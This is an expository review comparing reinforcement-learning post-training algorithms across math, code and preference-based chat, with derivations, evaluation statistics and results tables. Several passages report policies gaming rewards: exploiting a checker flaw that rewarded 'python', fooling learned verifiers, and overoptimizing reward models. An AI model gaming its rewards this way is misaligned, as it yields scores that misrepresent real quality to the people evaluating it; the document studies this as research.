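# Do Post-Training Algorithms That Win on Math and Code Also Win on Preference-Based Alignment?

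## Verifiable rewards, learned rewards and the algorithms compared

Post-training is further training that teaches a pretrained language model, which can do little more than continue text, to follow instructions, reason through problems or answer in ways that people prefer. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, the response gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response.

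Most of the discussion concerns five algorithms: REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO, GRPO and DPO. Researchers now compare them mostly on math and code, where a program can check answers immediately, without paid annotators. The same algorithms also train models to be helpful and harmless, which no program can check. Teams aligning a chat model therefore often choose an algorithm based on its math results. If the algorithms that win on math and code do not also win when the reward comes from human preferences, these teams are relying on the wrong evidence, and math scores would not reveal the mistake.

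Algorithms that win on math and code may not win on preference-based alignment, for several reasons. An algorithm may have high variance, meaning that its updates depend heavily on which few responses it happens to sample, and noisy preference scores could increase that variance. It may have bias, meaning that its updates are wrong on average, by an amount that could depend on the kind of reward. Or it may be very good at raising the score, a useful ability that becomes dangerous when the score is wrong.

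### Checkers and reward models

A math problem with a known answer gives the simplest reward. The policy writes a solution, and a program extracts the final answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs tests instead. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model. They attribute the term's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that paired such rewards with GRPO.

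No program can check which of two replies to a worried patient is the kinder or the more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

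P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the response the annotator chose and y₋ the one the annotator turned down. Suppose the reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.0. It then predicts the annotator's choice with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the annotator chosen the other response, the predicted probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would have pulled the two scores toward the opposite order.

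This formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A reward-model score of 3 therefore means little by itself, while a checker's score of 1 means that the answer matched. The learned score is also continuous. A checker gives four correct solutions the same score of 1, but a reward model gives four decent replies to a chat prompt slightly different scores, and some of those differences are noise.

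Rewards in RLVR can be wrong, as they can in RLHF, because checkers make mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular math checkers on solutions from a strong open reasoning model. Answers that passed were correct more than 99% of the time, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a dataset of harder problems. A rule-based checker can reject "3 hours" because the reference reads "180 minutes". Better models had their correct answers rejected more often. Code tests make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests.

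The kind of error a checker makes matters more than the number of errors. When errors are random, the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. The difference keeps its sign, so learning is slower but still moves in the right direction. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math test with rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, researchers gave the checker a flaw that the policy could learn to exploit: it rewarded "python" regardless of the answer. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

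So it is better to distinguish the two rewards by how easily the policy can find and exploit their errors. A neural network that scores free text gives the policy many more openings than a rule that compares final answers, including in mathematics. When Huang and colleagues used fine-tuned language models to catch correct answers that the rules missed, some policies learned to fool those models. Results on math also do not always come from exact rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used it on math problems with a learned reward model trained on a rule's judgments.

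### The KL penalty

A reward model is trustworthy only near the kind of text on which annotators compared responses. RLHF therefore does not maximize the score alone. The standard objective is

maximize E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, π is the current policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the current policy's responses. Developers often apply the penalty by subtracting β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) from each response's reward. With β = 0.05, a response that is ten times as likely under π as under π₀ loses 0.05 × ln 10 ≈ 0.12 points.

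*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token, the word or word fragment a model writes in one step. The penalty's stated purpose is to limit overoptimization, in which the policy's score keeps rising after real quality starts to fall. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, because without it the policy can settle on a single high-scoring answer.

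RLVR usually uses a weaker penalty for drifting from the frozen copy of the model, or none. In *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that a verifiable reward leaves less to exploit, and that some recipes drop the frozen copy altogether, which saves memory. This complicates comparisons across studies, because "PPO on math" often has little or no penalty while "PPO on chat" has a stronger one. If algorithms rank differently on math and chat, the difference in penalty may be part of the reason.

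### The five update rules

The four online algorithms, which train on responses the policy has just written, share one core. Lambert writes it as a product of two factors in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind that course. The first factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the weights to make response y more likely. The second is the advantage, which is how much better y did than expected. Training makes y more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in where they get the expected result.

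**REINFORCE** is the oldest and simplest. It can work with one response per prompt:

update ∝ (R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where R is the reward, after any KL penalty, and b is a baseline such as the running average of past rewards. Without a baseline, a reward model whose scores all lie near 10 would cause every update to strengthen whatever the policy happened to write. Subtracting b removes most of that noise. It introduces no bias as long as b does not depend on the response in question, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

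**RLOO**, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, samples k responses to the same prompt and uses the other k − 1 as the baseline for each:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) · (sum of Rⱼ over all j ≠ i),

where Rᵢ is the reward of response i and Aᵢ its advantage. The update is the average of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) over the k responses. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, took this estimator from earlier work and argued for it in RLHF. They treat the whole response as one action, on the ground that the reward model scores only complete responses.

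**PPO** works token by token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. It trains a second network, the value model or critic, whose output V(sₜ) predicts the reward still to come from sₜ, the prompt plus the text before token t. The error in that prediction at each step is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at token t, usually zero, apart from the KL penalty, until the response ends. The advantage adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

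Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ ranges from 0 to 1 and trades variance against bias. At λ = 1, the sum reduces to the reward that followed minus V(sₜ), which is noisy but not biased by the critic's errors. At λ = 0, the advantage relies on the critic's next prediction, which makes it less noisy but biased when that prediction is wrong.

PPO also limits the size of each update. Let ρₜ be the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximizes the average of

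min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ),

where clip holds ρₜ within the two bounds and ε is a small number, 0.2 in the version that did best in the original tests. Take a token with advantage +1 that has already become 30% likelier since sampling. The unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term 1.2. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so PPO stops pushing. If the advantage were −1, the minimum would be the unclipped −1.3, and the correction would go ahead. The price of all this is memory. As Ahmadian and colleagues point out, PPO can require four large networks at once: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the critic.

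**GRPO** keeps PPO's clipping and discards the critic. It samples k responses to a prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₖ)) / std(r₁, …, rₖ),

where rᵢ is the response's reward and std the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each response and then over the group. It subtracts the KL penalty there, in the training loss, and leaves the rewards untouched. The paper's own runs used 64 responses per question and β = 0.04.

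The rules look more alike than you would expect from their names when they are applied to a group of four responses. The table shows the advantage of a correct response and of a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For PPO, it shows the first token's advantage, with λ = 1 and a critic that predicts 0.5.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 | Rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average, here 0.5 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
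| RLOO | The other three responses | +0.67 / −0.67 | +1.00 / −0.33 |
| PPO | The critic's prediction, here 0.5 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| GRPO | Group mean, then division by the standard deviation | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.73 / −0.58 |

For four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO compares each response with the mean reward of the other three. That mean is 1/3 for a correct response and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages are +2/3 and −2/3. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, which gives +1 and −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with k − 1 in the denominator, where k is the number of responses, gives ±0.87.) With advantages of ±1, GRPO takes a step in the same direction as RLOO but 1.5 times as long, and on this one group a lower learning rate would cancel the difference. Lambert proves that, for any group, GRPO's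 advantage without the division by the standard deviation equals RLOO's exactly when multiplied by k/(k − 1).

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the GRPO step is 1.73 times RLOO's, so lopsided groups gain weight. With a reward model, the division can also magnify small differences that are only noise. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, both RLOO and GRPO give every response an advantage of zero, and the prompt has no effect. This happens often with a checker but almost never with a reward model, whose scores seldom tie.

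**DPO** takes another road. It needs no separate reward model and in its basic form no fresh responses, only a fixed dataset of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalized objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). When this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, Z(x) cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

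−log σ(β log(π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x))).

At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the other lowers the loss to about 0.63. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. DPO can also train on math if correct solutions are paired with incorrect ones, which is how *DeepSeekMath* treats it. The group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 would supply four such pairs.

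### How researchers score chat models

A math benchmark counts correct answers. For chat, researchers mostly ask another language model, an AI judge, which of two responses is better, and report the win rate. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, it gives the probability that the new response is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, built from questions that users had put to chatbots (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). Its judge compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, twice, with the responses shown in both orders. A Bradley-Terry model is then fitted to the 1,000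 ratings to produce a score.

Judges favor long answers. When Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's baseline model with itself under different instructions, its win rate rose from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible, without any further training. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Under this control, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena-Hard has the same bias. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail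 raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but the advantage disappeared once Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting.

Length control is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's length-controlled rate from 23% to 29% just by asking for different lengths. Results for newer judges are mixed. All five of the 2026 language-model judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still had a verbosity bias, though the position bias seen in earlier judges had nearly vanished. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, but one, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred concise ones. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges. It used only one benchmark and one grading rubric, however, and warns against generalizing.

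This matters for comparing algorithms because training can change how long a model's answers are. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models that had gone through RLHF. If an algorithm wins on chat while making answers longer, it may have won because of their length, and readers can't check this unless the study reports response lengths.

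### What would count as transfer

The claim that results transfer from math to preferences can mean at least three things. The strongest is that algorithms rank in the same order on both kinds of task. A weaker version is that the same algorithm comes first on both, even if the rest of the order differs. The weakest is that a single design change, such as removing the critic, helps on both or hurts on both. A practitioner who only has to choose an algorithm needs the second version to be true. Someone who wants to understand why algorithms work may learn more from the third.

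These claims also differ in how likely they are to hold by chance. If the rankings were unrelated, five algorithms would land in the same order once in 120 times, the same algorithm would come first one time in five, and a single design change would have the same sign half the time. One shared winner is therefore weak evidence, and one shared sign is very little. Even if the sign matches every time, a two-sided test needs six independent comparisons to reach the conventional 5% level.

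The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of algorithms and D is the sum of the squared differences between each algorithm's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With five algorithms, swapping one pair of neighbors gives D = 2 and a correlation of 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 have a correlation of at least 0.9 and another 5 have one of −0.9 or lower, so the two-sided probability of a result this extreme by chance is 8.3%. Only a perfect correlation, at 1.7%, is significant at the 5% level. With four algorithms, even a perfect correlation is not significant. With six the correlation must reach 0.886, and with ten 0.648. A low correlation among five algorithms likewise doesn't prove that the rankings differ.

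Claims that an advantage fails to transfer need the same care. A reversal requires algorithm A to beat B on one task and lose to B on the other, each time by more than noise explains. If A leads by 6 points on a math test and by 1 point on chat, there is no reversal. A's lead may have shrunk, but even that is hard to tell because the math score is based on correct answers and the chat score on a judge's preferences. If A leads clearly on math and trails by 1 point on chat with a standard error of 3.5, the chat result is compatible with a true lead for A of several points. Li and colleagues account for this uncertainty in a measure for comparing benchmarks. A pair of models counts as 1 if both benchmarks separate the two with confidence and agree on the order, as −1 if both separate them but disagree (a reversal), and as 0 otherwise. Zeros can be very common. Among 20 well-known chat models,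 MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena but separated only 22.6% of the pairs with confidence. Models trained from one starting model with five different algorithms will usually score closer together than those 20, which came from different companies and generations.

The noise in a win rate depends mostly on the number of prompts. A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60% on 200 prompts that is 3.5 points, which puts the true rate roughly between 53% and 67%. When two algorithms are compared directly, this is enough to show that the winner is ahead, but 55% would not be. The comparison is noisier when each algorithm is measured against a common baseline. If one wins 60% and the other 55%, the 5-point gap has a standard error of nearly 5 points, or somewhat less if the analysis pairs the verdicts prompt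 by prompt. With all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, the standard error of a single win rate falls to about 1.7 points.

Math tests also have sampling error. AIME, a competition exam often used in research, has 30 problems a year, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points from the choice of problems alone. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. All these figures reflect only the sampling error of the test. Two training runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds also produce different models, so a study with one run per algorithm cannot show whether a difference comes from the algorithm or the seed, however many prompts it uses.

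## Online and offline training on code, mathematics and chat

Offline DPO takes much less time to run than the four online algorithms, because generating new responses takes up most of an online run. By early 2024, academic groups were getting strong benchmark results with DPO, while companies had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. Two studies that year compared the algorithms directly, and both tested the trained models on code as well as chat.

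### PPO and DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and PPO on both chat and code in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. For chat, they trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on the public datasets HH-RLHF (about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies) and SafeRLHF (more than 30,000 comparisons, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety). PPO's reward for chat came from a learned reward model. For code, they trained Code Llama models with up to 34 billion parameters on competitive programming problems from APPS and CodeContests. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 if it didn't.

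They also ran iterative DPO, which is partly online. The model generates new responses, a reward model or the test cases label them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle can repeat. Every run started from a model that had been trained to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning.

| Task and measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
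| SafeRLHF, safe responses (Llama 2) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness (Llama 2) | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems (34B) | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems (34B) | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, test problems (34B) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On APPS, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs passes. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, runs them on the public tests, and submits ten for the hidden tests.

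PPO beat DPO on both chat and code, but by much more on code. On HH-RLHF, DPO improved on the supervised model, and iterative DPO closed about 60% of the remaining gap to PPO. On code, both versions of DPO did worse than the supervised model. The DPO model for CodeContests solved no problems and often wrote meaningless snippets. PPO also needed a large model to succeed on code. With 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 30.0% for the supervised model and 20.9% for iterative DPO.

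PPO's lead on code also depended on tuning. With a batch size of 64 and without advantage normalization, PPO lowered the 34B model's pass rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO. Normalizing the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and replacing the frozen reference model with a slowly updated one raised it to 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and untuned PPO already beat both versions of DPO. If Xu and colleagues had tested only untuned PPO, they would have reported that it beat iterative DPO on chat but lost to it on code.

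DPO also had worse training data for code. When none of the model's five sampled programs passed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the preferred response. For CodeContests, plain DPO trained entirely on programs from the dataset. These may look very little like what the model would write, a difference that matters for DPO.

The size of the chat lead is uncertain as well. When GPT-4 compared the two models' replies on HH-RLHF, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. The standard error of that 12-point gap would be about 8 points with 100 prompts and under 3 with 1,000. PPO led iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

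Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used code and math only as tests. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, on five preference datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs from each. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used the prompts from the same dataset and a reward model fitted to the same pairs. This comparison shows which skills benefit when an online algorithm replaces an offline one and the preference labels stay the same. It can't show what happens when the reward becomes exact, because no run in it used a checker's reward.

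| Skill | PPO minus DPO, average | Datasets where PPO led, of five | PPO minus DPO on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Reasoning, including math | +1.3 | 3 | +1.0 |
| Coding | +2.9 | 5 | +1.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | 1 | −2.0 |
| Safety | +2.3 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | 3 | +0.4 |
| All skills | +0.7 | 5 | +0.1 |

Coding was the only skill on which PPO beat DPO with every dataset. PPO's average lead on safety came mostly from the dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, where it scored 12.1 points higher than DPO. Over the other four datasets, DPO led on safety by 0.2 points. PPO's average lead on reasoning came mostly from Nectar, a dataset of AI-ranked responses, where PPO led by 5.4 points.

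The instruction-following score in the table combines chat benchmarks with a test of explicit constraints, such as a minimum number of words, so it can hide gains on chat. On AlpacaEval alone, with length control, PPO led by 3.4 points on average. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with one dataset, PPO led by 5.6 points on instruction following but only 0.3 on coding. The apparent advantage on code in the table therefore depends partly on the base model. PPO also made the Tülu models more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which may account for some of its lead on math.

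### Why fresh responses help

DPO's loss contains only the two responses in each pair. It places no direct limit on what happens to all the responses that the dataset leaves out. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. The original policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss then reduces to

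log(1 + (b/a)^β),

where a and b are the new probabilities of the first and second response. Only their ratio counts. With β = 0.1, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0 has a loss of 0.59. So does a policy that gives them 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, even though it nearly always writes something that no annotator has seen. Pushing b to zero minimizes the loss wherever the rest of the probability goes.

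The policy that maximizes PPO's objective multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response that starts at zero probability stays there. This protection against unseen responses is weaker in real language models, which give almost every response some probability. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

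Online training can also correct this kind of drift. If the policy starts to write the third response often, it will sample that response in training, and a low score will make it less likely. Offline DPO has no such score, and the problem grows as the policy moves away from the text in the dataset.

A related problem affects even responses inside the dataset. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO and RLHF objectives match only if the best policy under RLHF prefers the responses that people preferred, a condition that often fails in practice. DPO rewards improvement relative to the original policy, so its loss can fall while the policy still favors the rejected response. Suppose the original policy writes the preferred response with probability 0.01 and the rejected one with probability 0.20. If training changes these to 0.02 and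 0.10, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63 at β = 0.1, but the policy is still five times as likely to write the rejected response. Pairs drawn from the policy's own recent output should have less of this problem, because the policy writes both responses fairly often.

Experiments on chat data support the general idea. On SafeRLHF, DPO produced only 55.4% safe responses when Xu and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset. When they first fine-tuned that model on safe responses from SafeRLHF, so that its outputs already resembled those in the preference pairs, DPO reached 71.8%. Iterative DPO, which trains on fresh responses, produced 86.7%, 99.7%, 99.9% and 99.9% safe responses over four rounds, but helpfulness barely changed and stayed well below PPO's.

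Even PPO does slightly worse when its samples are slightly old. Ivison and colleagues sped up PPO by having the policy generate 512 responses at a time instead of 64, so the policy had already changed by the time it trained on the later ones. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, tested whether offline training does worse because its datasets contain worse responses or cover too few kinds of response. Neither explanation was sufficient on its own. In the same experiments, policies trained offline became good at telling which of two responses was better but were worse at writing good ones, while policies trained online showed the opposite pattern.

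None of this clearly predicts a larger gain on one kind of task. On hard code problems the policy may never produce a correct program, so the correct solutions in an offline dataset have to come from elsewhere, and the mismatch between the data and the policy is large from the start. If the pairs are sampled from the policy before training, the mismatch starts at zero and grows as training changes the policy. How far the policy moves depends on the length of training and on β, which researchers often set differently for math and chat.

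However, a checker is about as accurate on new solutions as on old ones, while a reward model may become less accurate as the policy drifts. Fresh samples could therefore improve the true quality of chat responses less than the reward scores suggest.

### The same methods on math and chat

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a much cleaner test because it compares DPO and GRPO on both kinds of task, always starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also varies how often DPO's trained weights are copied to the model that generates responses. Copying them every s steps makes training fully online at s = 1 and semi-online at s = 10 or 100. Offline DPO never updates the generating model.

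For math, the policy trained on problems from NuminaMath, which held 261,440 problems after filtering, and a program checked its final answers against the reference answers. Each DPO pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For chat, the policy trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT. An open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Offline DPO therefore used the policy's own responses on both tasks, which avoids the main flaw in the 2024 code experiments.

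The math results are percentages of correct answers, with the reported standard errors in parentheses.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
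| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

For chat, two versions of GPT-4 judged the responses. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates with standard errors. For Arena-Hard the study gives 95% intervals, which extend 1.4 to 2.9 points to either side. (Two column headings in the original table are swapped, as a later table in the same paper shows; the order here is corrected.)

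| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 (1.3) | 32.0 (1.6) | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 (1.5) | 39.4 (1.7) | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 (1.0) | 61.1 (1.6) | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 (1.2) | 58.5 (1.5) | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 (1.0) | 62.8 (1.5) | 60.1 | 50.4 |
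| GRPO | 75.2 (1.2) | 59.1 (1.4) | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO outperforms offline DPO on both math and chat. Offline DPO scores lowest of the trained models in all seven columns. It trails online DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 (standard error of the difference 2.0) and by 3.2 points on NuminaMath (standard error 0.8). On AMC23, a test built from a school competition, no difference between trained models exceeds the error. On chat, offline DPO trails by 12 to 30 points, well beyond the reported errors.

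The order of the other methods is much less settled. Four of them were run on both math and chat. Averaged across columns, their order on math is online DPO, GRPO, semi-online DPO with s = 10, and offline DPO. On chat, GRPO and semi-online DPO swap places, for a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four methods, that correlation is no evidence either way. On math, the top three methods are all within about one standard error of each other.

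On chat, some of those gaps are too large to be noise from the test, but they don't all favor the same algorithm. On AlpacaEval, online DPO beats GRPO by 7.9 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, about five standard errors, and by 3.7 points with GPT-4o, less than two standard errors. On Arena-Hard, online DPO leads by 5.1 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but GRPO leads by 3.9 with GPT-4o, and the 95% intervals do not overlap in either case. A reader who saw the Arena-Hard results from only one judge would therefore be confident in a ranking that is possibly wrong.

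The errors printed with the math scores, 0.5 or 0.6 points, must describe the spread between single passes through the test, because they are too large for the 50-pass averages that the study reports. With 1,980 test problems, the sampling of answers can't make the accuracy of one pass vary by much more than 1 point, and an average over 50 passes is about seven times as precise as a single pass. On this reading, online DPO's lead of 0.8 points over GRPO on NuminaMath is more than luck in sampling answers. It could still come from the choice of problems or the random seed of the training run, which the printed errors don't cover.

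#### Why online DPO and GRPO score alike

The similarity on math is less surprising once the two updates are side by side. Wu, Ma and colleagues, in *It Takes Two*, recast GRPO as a form of contrastive learning, meaning that it learns from the contrast between better and worse responses, and connect it to DPO. The link is easiest to see with two responses to a prompt, one right and one wrong. GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, so its update, leaving the KL penalty aside, is proportional to

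∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x).

Differentiating the DPO loss gives the same expression multiplied by β(1 − σ(m)), where m is the difference inside σ in that loss. The factor 1 − σ(m) starts at one half and shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair. Apart from this weighting, the two algorithms update the policy in the same direction when they are trained on the same fresh responses.

Lanchantin and colleagues found further signs of this on math. They paired every correct response with every incorrect one, so that DPO used the whole group as GRPO does, and then added GRPO's loss to that version. Neither change made a substantial difference. With a reward model, the updates differ more because DPO keeps only the best and worst responses and doesn't use the size of the gap between their scores. This may be one reason the two methods' results differ on chat but barely on math, though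 the study doesn't test it.

Their GRPO also differs from the standard algorithm. In their formula, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation, and the loss is not averaged over each response's length. They make one update per batch of responses, so PPO's clipping never takes effect. By the identity Lambert proves, this is RLOO up to a constant factor, apart from the KL penalty. The results therefore apply as much to RLOO as to GRPO, and they don't show how omitting the division affects performance.

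#### Settings that changed with the task

DPO also used different settings on the two tasks. Its β was 0.1 on math and 0.01 on chat, so the loss did much less to keep the policy close to its starting point on chat. GRPO's penalty was 0.001 on both. Semi-online and online DPO periodically replaced the reference copy π₀ with a newer one in math training but kept the original in chat training. Without the replacement, online DPO on math could collapse into very short answers, and its reward fell.

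Semi-online DPO with s = 100 scored highest on two of the three math tests, but the researchers found it too unstable to use with the chat settings. The chat run had only 1,000 prompts and trained on 32 at a time, so 100 steps meant about three passes through the data before the policy generated new responses.

#### Which task gained more

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement over the starting model on most of the math and chat benchmarks. On Math500, the starting model scored 47.4, offline DPO 53.7 and online DPO 58.7, so offline training delivered 56% of the gain. The share was 44% on NuminaMath and 55% on AMC23. On chat, it was between 44% and 46% in three columns and 24% in the fourth, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. By this measure, math and chat look much more alike than they do in raw points, where fresh responses helped chat far more. The share is a fairer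 measure because points on AlpacaEval and Math500 are different units, and every method moved the chat scores further.

Even the remaining difference may have little to do with the kind of reward. The chat run lasted 1,500 steps, or about 48 passes through its 1,000 prompts, while the math run drew on a pool more than 200 times as large. On each pass through the chat prompts, online DPO trained on new responses, while offline DPO reused the same pairs. Choosing the best checkpoint on separate prompts protects offline DPO from the worst effects of this repetition, but doesn't make its training data more varied.

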